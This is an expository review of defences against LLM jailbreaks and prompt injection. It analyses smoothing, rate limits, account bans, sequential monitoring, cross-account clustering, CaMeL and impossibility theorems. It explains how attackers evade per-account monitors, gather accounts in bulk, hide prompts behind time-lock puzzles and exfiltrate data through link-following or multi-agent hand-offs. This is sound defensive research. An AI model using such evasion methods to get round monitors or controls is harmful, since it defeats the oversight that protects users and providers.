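The proof covers only two or three changed tokens, partly because small changes in wording can change what a request means. The researchers estimate that changing about three well-chosen tokens is enough to remove the harmful meaning from a typical test request. Beyond that point the prompt may be harmless, and a correct detector should stop flagging it. But a person can also reword a harmful request completely and keep its meaning, and the proof doesn't cover that many changes.

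### Attacks by meaning

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreak prompts in fluent language, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attack in these prompts is the story itself, which still makes sense with a few misspelled words, so there is no fragile string for a defence to break.

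Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down how they expected each defence to fail if its assumption was wrong. They expected SmoothLLM, for example, to leave a model's behaviour roughly unchanged.

| Defence | Average success rate | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.16% | 20% | 43% |
| Masking and refilling | 10.66% | 36% | 28% |
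| Rewriting with the same meaning | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Filtering out improbable text | 11.53% | 11% | 52% |

The other four models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so a defence could only make their results worse, which also limited how far the averages could fall. No defence came close to fully protecting the two vulnerable models. Erase-and-check had the same success rate whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as the researchers had predicted for an attack with no removable part. The detector for improbable text never fired on its main signal in 3,000 tests.

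The audit also reports that defences made models less safe in 11 of 30 combinations. The largest rise was Phi-4's, from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the random characters disrupt surface patterns that the model's refusals depend on, while leaving the story readable. This is possible, and a vote can amplify such an effect, but the evidence is weak because the rise has a p-value of about 0.03, and chance alone would produce one or two results that extreme in 30 comparisons.

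Another result suggests that something other than the defences was changing the success rates. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it shouldn't make a model comply more often, yet the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from zero to 11% when it was used. New samples, judge errors or some other difference in the set-up presumably caused that rise, and could have caused much of the rise on Phi-4.

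Masking 30% of the tokens and asking the model to fill the gaps halved the attack success rate on Granite (p < 0.001), the strongest statistical result in these comparisons. The same defence seemed to make Phi-4 easier to attack, so an operator would have to test it on their own model before relying on it.

The prompts also came mostly from public sources, and nobody adapted them to the defences, which made the attacks easier to defend against. The audit is therefore good evidence that the assumptions behind these defences often fail for ordinary jailbreaks, but it doesn't measure what a determined attacker could achieve.

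### What smoothing costs

A system that runs ten copies of every prompt does about ten times as much computation. In Lin and colleagues' tests, an answer took 7.7 seconds with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds for an ordinary one. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and stopped GCG almost as well as ten, but a vote between only two copies does little to correct mistakes.

SmoothLLM also gives legitimate users worse answers, because the model reads damaged text. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Lin and colleagues found a larger effect on detailed instructions. SmoothLLM roughly halved the share of instructions that three small models followed correctly, and cut GPT-3.5's share from 63.2% to 44.0%.

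Most of this second drawback is avoidable. Robey and colleagues tried a version that uses the altered copies only to decide whether to refuse. It refuses if every copy draws a harmful answer, and otherwise answers the original prompt. This version followed instructions as well as the undefended model did, and protected against GCG and PAIR about as well as the original defense. But if even one copy draws a harmless answer, the model receives the attacker's intact prompt and must refuse it by itself.

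GCG makes about 256,000 queries to produce one attack string, and SmoothLLM needs at most 20 to respond to a prompt, so Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker does most of the computing. But the attacker makes those queries only once for each string, while the defender runs extra copies of every user's prompt. With ten copies, the defender's extra queries exceed 256,000 after about 28,500 prompts, nearly all of which will come from people who aren't attackers.

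## How much protection do rate limits, monitoring and account bans add?

Smoothing and similar defences lower the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also control how many attempts an attacker gets. It can slow the attempts with a rate limit, which caps how many prompts an account can send in a given time, or end them by banning the account.

### Slowing attempts and ending them

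On its own, a rate limit only delays an attacker. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker needs 693 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. That takes about a week at 100 prompts a day and about ten weeks at ten a day. An attacker with ten accounts can cut the ten weeks back to one.

Rate limits protect more if the company uses the delay to respond. Suppose an attacker finds a wording that always works and can send 100 prompts a day from one account. The attacker gets at most 100 harmful answers from that account if the company blocks the wording within a day, but 3,000 if blocking it takes a month.

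A ban lowers the chance that the attacker ever succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. Let S be the chance of succeeding before a ban. The attacker either succeeds at once or, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), fails without getting banned and is back at the start. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives

S = p / (p + d − pd).

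The table shows the results when p is 0.1%.

| Chance of a ban after each failure | Chance of success with one account | Accounts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, given enough time | 1 |
| 1% | 9.1% | about 7 |
| 5% | 2.0% | about 35 |
| 20% | 0.5% | about 139 |
| 100% | 0.1% | about 693 |

When bans are much more likely than successes, S is close to p/d, so doubling the ban rate protects about as well as halving the success rate. But this protection applies to each account separately. At a 5% ban rate, an account lasts about 20 attempts on average, so 35 accounts allow nearly 700 attempts, about as many as an attacker needs for an even chance of success without bans. With bans, the attacker still needs the same number of attempts but has to get a new account every 20 or so.

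A ban also can't take back an answer the attacker already has, so it works best against projects that need many answers. In the earlier ten-step task, where each attempt at a step succeeds 10% of the time, a 5% ban rate leaves an attacker with one account a 2.4% chance of finishing. An attacker who can save the answers and open new accounts will finish, using between five and six accounts on average.

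### What a new account costs

If each attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and gets the account banned with probability d, and replacing a banned account costs A, then the first success costs about (c + dA)/p on average. When p is 0.1% and d is 5%, bans add $50 to that cost if accounts are $1 each and $25,000 if they are $500 each.

Organised groups can get accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. Companies like these buy access from resellers, which open new accounts as Anthropic bans old ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

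The three companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account. If a request had a 0.1% success rate, 670 attempts from a single account would have a nearly even chance of succeeding at least once. This probably overstates an attacker's chances, because many of the companies' prompts looked harmless individually. An account that kept asking for help with weapons would probably be banned sooner.

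A lone attacker may struggle to get even 35 accounts if each one needs an identity document. Anthropic's identity check requires a selfie and rejects photocopies and digital IDs, but according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, it applies only to select users and "for a few use cases". When a US government order made Anthropic exclude foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company suspended access for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

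### When ordinary users get banned

A company can't simply ban everyone its classifiers flag, because they also flag ordinary users. Suppose a service has 10 million ordinary users who each send 1,000 prompts a year, and its classifiers flag 0.05% of their exchanges, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for ordinary traffic. The average user would be flagged about once every two years. If 5% of flags led to a ban, the company would ban about 250,000 ordinary users a year. Even if it also banned 1,000 attackers, more than 99% of the people it banned would be innocent.

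Waiting for several flags before banning a user would solve this problem if false flags fell on users at random. With a rule of five flags in a month, the company would then wrongly ban fewer than one of the 10 million users a year. But false flags fall more often on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Suppose 10,000 of the users are biologists or security researchers, and the classifiers flag 5% of their prompts. They would average about four flags a month, and the company would ban nearly all of them within a year.

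Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher, since most banned users never appealed.

These totals are also a poor measure of how well bans stop jailbreaks, because Anthropic bans people for repeated misuse, for breaking other terms of service, and for signing up from a country it doesn't serve. To use the ban formula, an outsider would need to know how often a failed jailbreak attempt leads to a ban.

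### Adding up the evidence

A sequential test weighs each new piece of evidence as it arrives. A common version, called CUSUM, keeps a running score G for each account and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold:

G_i = max(0, G_(i−1) + ℓ_i).

Here ℓ_i is the natural logarithm of how many times as likely the latest result is for an attacker as for an ordinary user. Suppose the designer assumes that classifiers flag 50% of an attacker's prompts and 0.05% of an ordinary user's. A flag is then 1,000 times as likely for an attacker, so it adds ln(1,000), or 6.9, to the score. An unflagged prompt is about half as likely for an attacker, so it subtracts 0.69. With a threshold of 40, six flags in a row raise an alarm, and an attacker flagged at the assumed 50% rate triggers it after about 14 prompts on average.

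For a given rate of false alarms, the test detects attacks almost as quickly as any test can, but only if the score tends to fall during ordinary use and rise during an attack. In this example, the score tends to rise only if the classifiers flag more than about 9% of an account's prompts. An attacker who makes occasional attempts among ordinary prompts stays below that rate. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, a monitor of this kind missed 88% of successful jailbreaks.

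If the designer instead assumed that classifiers flag only 1% of an attacker's prompts, the score would tend to rise for anyone with more than about 0.3% of their prompts flagged.

| Share of prompts flagged | Who this might be | Score if the test assumes 50% | Score if the test assumes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | An ordinary user | Tends to fall | Tends to fall |
| 5% | A patient attacker or a security researcher | Tends to fall | Tends to rise |
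| 50% | An impatient attacker | Tends to rise | Tends to rise |

The more sensitive test would catch the patient attacker after about 300 prompts, but it would catch the researcher just as quickly. A test that only counts flags can't distinguish the two, so a person or another model has to review what they asked for.

### Linking attempts from different accounts

Scoring each account separately doesn't help much against an attacker with many accounts. To counter such an attacker, a provider has to recognise when differently worded prompts from different accounts are attempts at the same request.

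*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to work on image classifiers. An attacker may send a classifier thousands of slightly different versions of one picture and learn from each result. In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed flagging users who sent an image too similar to their earlier ones. In 2022, a system called Blacklight compared images across all users. By 2023, other researchers had broken such defences with an attack that found how different its images had to be to avoid detection.

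Text is harder to compare than images because an attacker can change every word of a prompt and keep its meaning. Similar prompts are also less suspicious than similar images, since many ordinary people ask chatbots the same things.

Sabolić and colleagues tested a defence that groups prompts by meaning, whichever account they come from. Once a group has five prompts, a second model checks a sample to see whether the group looks like an attack. If it does, the system blocks every later prompt in that group.

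The researchers used 35 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if the filter let the request through, without checking whether a model would then have answered. Against a classifier that judged each prompt separately, PAIR succeeded on 80% of the requests. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which learns only from whether each prompt gets blocked, succeeded on 77%. Grouping cut these rates to 9% and 0%. Attacks designed to beat the grouping still succeeded on nearly every request, so the defence is much better at stopping known methods than at stopping an attacker who studies it.

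Grouping also blocked 3.5% of ordinary prompts, while the classifier alone blocked 0.35%. On a service with a million ordinary prompts a day, that would mean 35,000 blocked prompts instead of 3,500. Sabolić and colleagues didn't try to lower the 3.5% rate, so a commercial system might block fewer.

The design comes from *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which addresses a different problem, in which an attacker splits a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks and gives them to agents on separate accounts. Their version also scores each conversation for suspicion and calls the second model only when a conversation or its group looks suspicious enough, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

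In a test with 100 ordinary conversations for every attack conversation, a monitor that linked conversations caught 65.8% of attacks and refused 1.47% of ordinary conversations. A monitor that judged conversations separately caught 55% with the same rate of false alarms. Linking helped, but at this ratio, a stream with 27,200 ordinary conversations and 272 attacks would produce about 400 false alarms. On a real service, where attacks are probably much rarer, false alarms would outnumber attacks by far more. With only ten ordinary conversations for every attack conversation, the linking monitor caught 81 to 87% of attacks, so its advantage in the test also depended on attacks being fairly common.

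Brown and colleagues found by accident that linking sessions also helps against retries. Six testers spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. They often reused variants of the same jailbreak after switching accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material built up in other sessions.

Providers can also link accounts without reading prompts. Anthropic says it traced the training-data campaigns partly through IP addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Sabolić and colleagues' defence had no such information, so their results may understate what a provider could detect.

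### Keeping the records

To link attempts, a provider must keep a record of earlier ones. Some businesses have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI leaves these customers' content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its existing safety systems for these customers check each interaction separately. It adds that some risks, such as repeated probing of safeguards or coordination across accounts, may be visible only across several interactions.

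Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of conversations with its most capable models on every platform that offers them. It added Fable 5.2 to these covered models in November. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives Best-of-N Jailbreaking as an example of an attack that becomes visible only across many requests. Staff can read a stored conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it.

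A 30-day record still leaves room for slow attacks. Suppose a monitor detects an attack only once it has 100 related prompts on record. An attacker who makes three attempts a day will never have more than 90 on record. But if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker will need nearly eight months for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for longer than 30 days, so an attacker can't count on blocked attempts being deleted from the record.

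Many businesses objected to the 30-day rule, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software looks for patterns of misuse, and the customer's staff review anything it flags. Eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until the system is ready. OpenAI has developed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which reports the type and severity of a problem to OpenAI without showing its staff the prompts.

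These compromises should work well when an outsider has stolen a company's password, because the company wants to know about the misuse. They offer less protection if the people who review the flags are the ones misusing the model. Attempts spread across several customers may also be harder to link when each customer holds its own records.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could combine refusals, bans and response times in one estimate. They write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for an imaginary AI assistant. Its central claim is that the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm. It covers attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

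Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered. Paid testers then try to get the answers from the protected assistant, and the developer records how many answers each tester gets and how long it takes. The testers should be more skilled than the novices, so that the estimate is more likely to overstate the risk than understate it.

When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds time to their total instead of banning them, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks and make the results noisier. A separate team measures how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try. With p at 0.1% and d at 5%, an attacker loses about 50 accounts for each success. If a new account took two hours to set up, bans would add about 100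 hours per success.

The next step is to work out how the extra time affects an attacker's chance of causing harm. Let p_pre(t) be a novice's chance of success after working for time t with an unprotected assistant, and p_post(t) the chance with the protected one. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs extra time E(r) to get r of them answered, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The novice ends up with the same answers and the same chance of success, but later. Many will give up before then. If a people a year make an attempt, each success causes damage D, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to work, the expected yearly harm is

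R = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt.

For example, suppose 100 novices a year start a project that needs 40 answers, and anyone who gets all 40 has a 10% chance of succeeding. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days, and 80 of the novices are willing to work that long, so about eight succeed a year. If refusals and bans add 90 days and only five novices are willing to work for 110 days, the expected number of successes falls to one every two years. The developer then subtracts the harm that would have happened without the assistant.

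Safeguards can also get worse after release, when many more people are looking for jailbreaks. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore keeps testing, pays for reported jailbreaks and buys others on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so one month is fast enough, though it wouldn't be if someone could cause the harm within days.

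Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The hardest input to measure is probably how long people are willing to work, which comes from expert judgement. If 20 novices in the example were willing to work for 110 days instead of five, the expected harm would quadruple. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, but a widely publicised one could attract more. The measured hours may be the most useful part of the method, because a developer can track them over time even if people disagree about the other inputs.

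The imaginary developer also updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. Real fixes can take longer. After researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It announced the classifier on June 30, 2026, 18 days after the government order that followed the discovery. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic now promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

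### Attacks with no account to ban

Rate limits, monitoring and account bans don't work on a model that people can download and run themselves. There is no account to ban and, as Pratap and colleagues point out, no provider checking for abuse. An attacker can retry as fast as their hardware allows. The developer can release a safer version but can't change the copies people already have.

Limits on accounts also do little against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker works through other people's accounts. In the earlier example, an attacker emails a hidden instruction to 1,000 inboxes. If the agent reading each inbox has an independent 0.1% chance of following the instruction, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent does. The 0.1% figure is about the single-attempt rate in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1.

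Each account receives only one attempt, so rate limits don't apply, and a ban would punish the victim. The results may not be independent, since the agents run the same model and read the same message. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance that the message works in all 1,000 inboxes and a 99.9% chance that it works in none.

Linking accounts is more useful here, because the same text turns up in many inboxes. If the provider recognised the message and blocked it after 100 agents had read it, the chance of at least one success would fall from 63% to 9.5%. Blocking it after ten agents had read it would reduce the chance to 1%. But agents that check email automatically could all read the message within minutes, so a fix that takes even a day would come too late.

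## What security claims can a probabilistic defence support?

Rate limits, bans and monitoring give an attacker fewer attempts, but each one still has some chance of success. That alone doesn't rule out a strong security claim, because cryptography also leaves attackers some chance. Someone who guesses a 128-bit encryption key at random could be right the first time. Cryptographers accept this because the probability is extremely small and they can show that it stays small whatever the attacker does.

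### How small is negligible?

Many encryption systems need large prime numbers. One way to check a candidate is the Solovay–Strassen test, which draws a random smaller number and does a calculation with both. A prime always passes. An odd number that isn't prime passes at most half the time, whichever number it is. If a computer repeats the test 128 times with fresh random draws, the chance that a non-prime passes every time is at most

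(1/2)^128 = 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39).

An attacker who had submitted a billion non-primes a second since the universe began would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting even one accepted.

Cryptographers call a probability like this negligible. Formally, a system has a security parameter n, such as the length of its key or the number of repetitions. The attacker's chance of success ε(n) is negligible if, for every fixed power c,

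ε(n) < 1/n^c once n is large enough.

The function 2^(−n) is negligible, but 1/n³ isn't. The definition allows for retries. If each attempt has a negligible chance ε(n) of succeeding, an attacker who makes n^k attempts has at most an n^k × ε(n) chance, which is still negligible. With a 1/n³ chance per attempt, an attacker would need only about two million attempts when n is 128, which is easy for a computer.

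### Why repetition works less well for refusals

The 128 repetitions would be nearly useless against a number that almost always passes. An older test, based on a theorem by Fermat, has this weakness. It catches most non-primes at least half the time, but rare exceptions called Carmichael numbers pass almost every time if all their factors are large. An attacker who can choose the number can therefore beat any practical number of repetitions.

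Refusals are more like the Fermat test. A model may refuse nearly every wording in a test, but nobody has proved a limit on its failure rate that holds for all wordings, and attackers look for the exceptions. For example, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded far more often against Opus 5 than the older attacker had.

Developers also have no setting that lowers the failure rate as far as they like. The number of altered copies in smoothing comes closest. If each copy had an independent 80% chance of resisting an attack, a majority vote among about 380 copies would fail with a probability of about 2^(−128). But extra copies help only against wordings that most copies resist. More safety training or a larger classifier may improve the measured rates, but no known formula relates either to the failure rate on the worst wording.

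The primality test's repetitions are independent because the computer makes fresh draws each time, but different safeguards often share weaknesses. Suppose a developer stacks 128 classifiers that each miss half of all attacks, and 1% of attacks fool all of them because the classifiers learned from similar examples. At least 1% of attacks will get through, however many similar classifiers the developer adds.

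Repeating checks can also block more legitimate prompts. A prime passes the primality test however many times the test is run. But if each of 128 classifiers independently flags 1% of ordinary prompts, and a single flag is enough to block a prompt, the system will block 72% of ordinary prompts. Even at 0.05% per classifier, it will block 6.2%. Requiring more flags would block fewer ordinary prompts, but would also let more attacks through.

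### Is 99% good enough?

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) rejects the argument that, because no security fix is certain, a defence against prompt injection is worthwhile if it works 99% of the time. Willison's counterexample is the fix for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from whatever the user typed. Used correctly, these queries give complete protection, and a programmer who makes a mistake can restore that protection by fixing it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison notes that some products claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security.

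*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. Databases handle commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He advises organisations to reduce the chance and impact of an attack, and not to use a language model if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

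The NCSC followed this with interim advice on AI agents on August 20, 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC warns against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards. The NCSC recommends running agents in a sandbox (an environment that limits what they can reach), blocking network connections by default, and giving each agent only the permissions its task requires.

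The case for accepting imperfect defences is that people already depend on many of them. Spam filters miss some spam and banks miss some fraud, but email and bank cards are still useful. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 fraudulent card payments of $50 and the bank stops 99% of them. The bank loses $5,000, which it can cover from its fees. But if the 10,000 attempts were aimed at stealing one customer database, about 100 would succeed, and the first would be enough to steal it. A 99% defence is therefore much more useful when each failure causes a small, repairable loss.

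What the defence replaces also matters. In August 2026, Willison discussed an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve or refuse commands proposed by a coding agent. Only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people for constant approval, but points out that it would still let 11% through. If an agent proposed ten such commands and auto mode's errors were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 69%.

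Anthropic also reported that none of 720 prompt injection attempts, based on 72 scenarios, succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. By the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% per attempt, or 4% if we count scenarios instead. Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. It got the agent to run code that loaded a malicious file from a downloaded archive. The agent never followed a hidden instruction, so this wasn't strictly prompt injection, but the attacker's code ran, and in a few cases auto mode blocked the agent's own attempt to stop it.

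In an earlier public challenge, people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and none got it to reveal a secret. If the attempts were independent, this puts an upper bound of about 0.05% on the success rate of similar emails. Willison took the result as a sign that training has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

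### Can the right prompt bring out any behaviour?

A developer might hope to solve the problem by making harmful behaviour extremely rare. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions, this isn't enough. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt s changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model continues as the bad source would are

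[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

The attacker therefore needs a prompt that the bad source is much more likely to produce than the good one. On average, each sentence drawn from the bad source multiplies the odds of the bad source over the good one by at least about e^β, where β measures how different the two sources are.

Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 5, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of the bad source by about 148. Its weight is 0.3% after three sentences, 33% after four, and nearly 99% after five.

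More precisely, they proved that some prompt with

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is enough to make the model behave almost as badly as the bad source, where ε is the remaining difference on a behaviour scale from −1 to 1. The length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the bad source a million times rarer adds only about three sentences if β is 5.

The same is true if the system samples several answers and returns the best-behaved one. With n answers, the attacker needs at most (ln n)/β more sentences, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds less than a sentence and a half. Fixed instructions telling the model to behave well help more, because the attacker's prompt then grows in proportion to the length of those instructions.

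According to the paper's abstract, the result covers any behaviour with a finite probability, within the limits of its framework. The framework requires the model to contain a bad source that behaves badly after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good source however long the prompt gets. A harmful answer that appears once in a billion samples could be a random accident with no such source behind it, so the result may not cover it.

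The theorem also proves only that a suitable prompt exists. Wolf and colleagues construct one by drawing sentences from the bad source, which an attacker can't normally access. In their experiments, they substituted a copy of Llama 2 13B that they had trained to behave badly. A few sentences from the copy made the original model express disagreeable attitudes. This supports the theory for an old model and a mild behaviour, but it doesn't show that an attacker could find a short prompt that gets weapons instructions from a current model.

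Safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. Wolf and colleagues offer this as an open conjecture, after estimating that β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the version without that training.

### Can a filter catch what the model misses?

Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks prompts before the model reads them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no such filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from innocent ones if it is much faster than the model.

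The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but takes a known amount of time to solve, even with many computers working together. One version asks for

r^(2^t) mod N,

where N is the product of two large primes. The usual way to solve it is to square r, then square the result, and so on t times. Someone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut. The attack has three steps:

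1. The attacker encrypts a harmful prompt, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted prompt together look like random bits.
2. The attacker generates an innocent-looking text with a simple language model, using those bits in place of the usual random draws.
3. The target model works backwards from the text to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful prompt and answers it.

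A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this text from ordinary text. If the filter blocked it, it would have to block harmless text too.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would probably accept. It also assumes that the filter is much less powerful than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because a developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter as the model.

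The target model is the argument's weak point, because the researchers designed it to decode hidden prompts. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes led to real attacks.

A similar theorem holds for filters that check the model's answers. Here, the harm in an answer is hidden behind a puzzle, so even a filter that runs for longer than the model can't detect it. This may be relevant to a long business plan with subtle harmful consequences. It is less relevant to clear instructions for making a bomb, because a filter can easily catch answers that are easy to recognise as harmful.

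Ball and colleagues' theorems support the conclusion that no fast filter can work for every possible model. This is narrower than their own conclusion, that filters outside a model can't make it safe. A developer therefore can't promise that a filter will secure any model a customer connects to it. But the theorems don't establish how often a particular classifier will fail on a particular model, so a developer still has to measure that failure rate.

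### Taking the decision away from the model

Both results concern systems that have to recognise bad text. A system can avoid the problem if ordinary software limits what the model can do. For example, if an assistant can read email but has no tool for sending it, no wording will make it send an email. David C recommends this kind of safeguard, along with a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only the permissions that person has.

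Fixed rules can also contain mistakes. Claude's chat service has a tool that opens web pages. To stop attackers from hiding private data in a web address, Anthropic limited the tool to addresses from the user or a search, but also allowed links on pages the tool had already opened. As Willison reported in July 2026, Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out a user's name by following them. The site also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. The flaw was closer to a mistake in a database query than to a jailbreak, because one change to the rule stopped the attack regardless of its wording.

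Permissions help less when an agent needs a risky tool to do its job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandboxed agent that is allowed to send email. An attacker can still get the agent to leak data in a message that looks normal.

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, which is designed for agents like this. Suppose a user asks it to find Bob's address in a group chat and tell him about a meeting.

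1. One model, which never sees the chat, writes a short program with the steps: read the chat, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the chat.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the chat and returns an address.
4. The software labels the address with where it came from and who may read it, then checks those labels against a policy before sending anything.

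An attacker who writes in the chat can't add a step to the program, because the program's author never reads the chat. The attacker may still be able to trick the second model into returning the wrong address. The policy check is meant to prevent this, for instance by refusing to send messages to an address from an untrusted source. But the real address also came from the chat, so the same rule would stop the agent from doing what the user asked.

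### What CaMeL costs and where it leaks

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL with and without its policy checks on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. With the checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 task runs (37.5%) with each of the two models, about half as many as with the checks off.

The checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but the basic design already stopped most of them. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 needed an action that the user's task would never include. In the other 47, the attack could succeed using only the planned steps. Even in those, attacks succeeded in only 3 of 141 runs on one model with the checks off. For an operator with little to lose, completing twice as many tasks without the checks may be worth that risk.

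Garby and colleagues also found ways for data to leak despite the checks. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it in a way that depends on secret data. But a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, and CaMeL then doesn't mark it. Retries can leak data too, because whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, such as whether a bank balance is above $500,000. If the program can be rerun with a different threshold each time, about 20 runs can reveal any whole-dollar balance below a million dollars.

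To rule out such leaks, Garby and colleagues designed a programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that it tracks these flows correctly. The theorem covers any program the model writes, even if an attacker controls the model completely, as long as the program doesn't use a command that marks untrusted data as trusted. The tool developer must also label data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive action. Some information can still leak through whether a program finishes.

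In tests with three models, the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both runs, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent used the special command to trust the file. Without that command, the attack fails, but the agent also can't complete the task when the file is genuine.

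A guarantee for one agent may also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents correctly treated the instruction as untrusted data, but passed it to the third as part of a request. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

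The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

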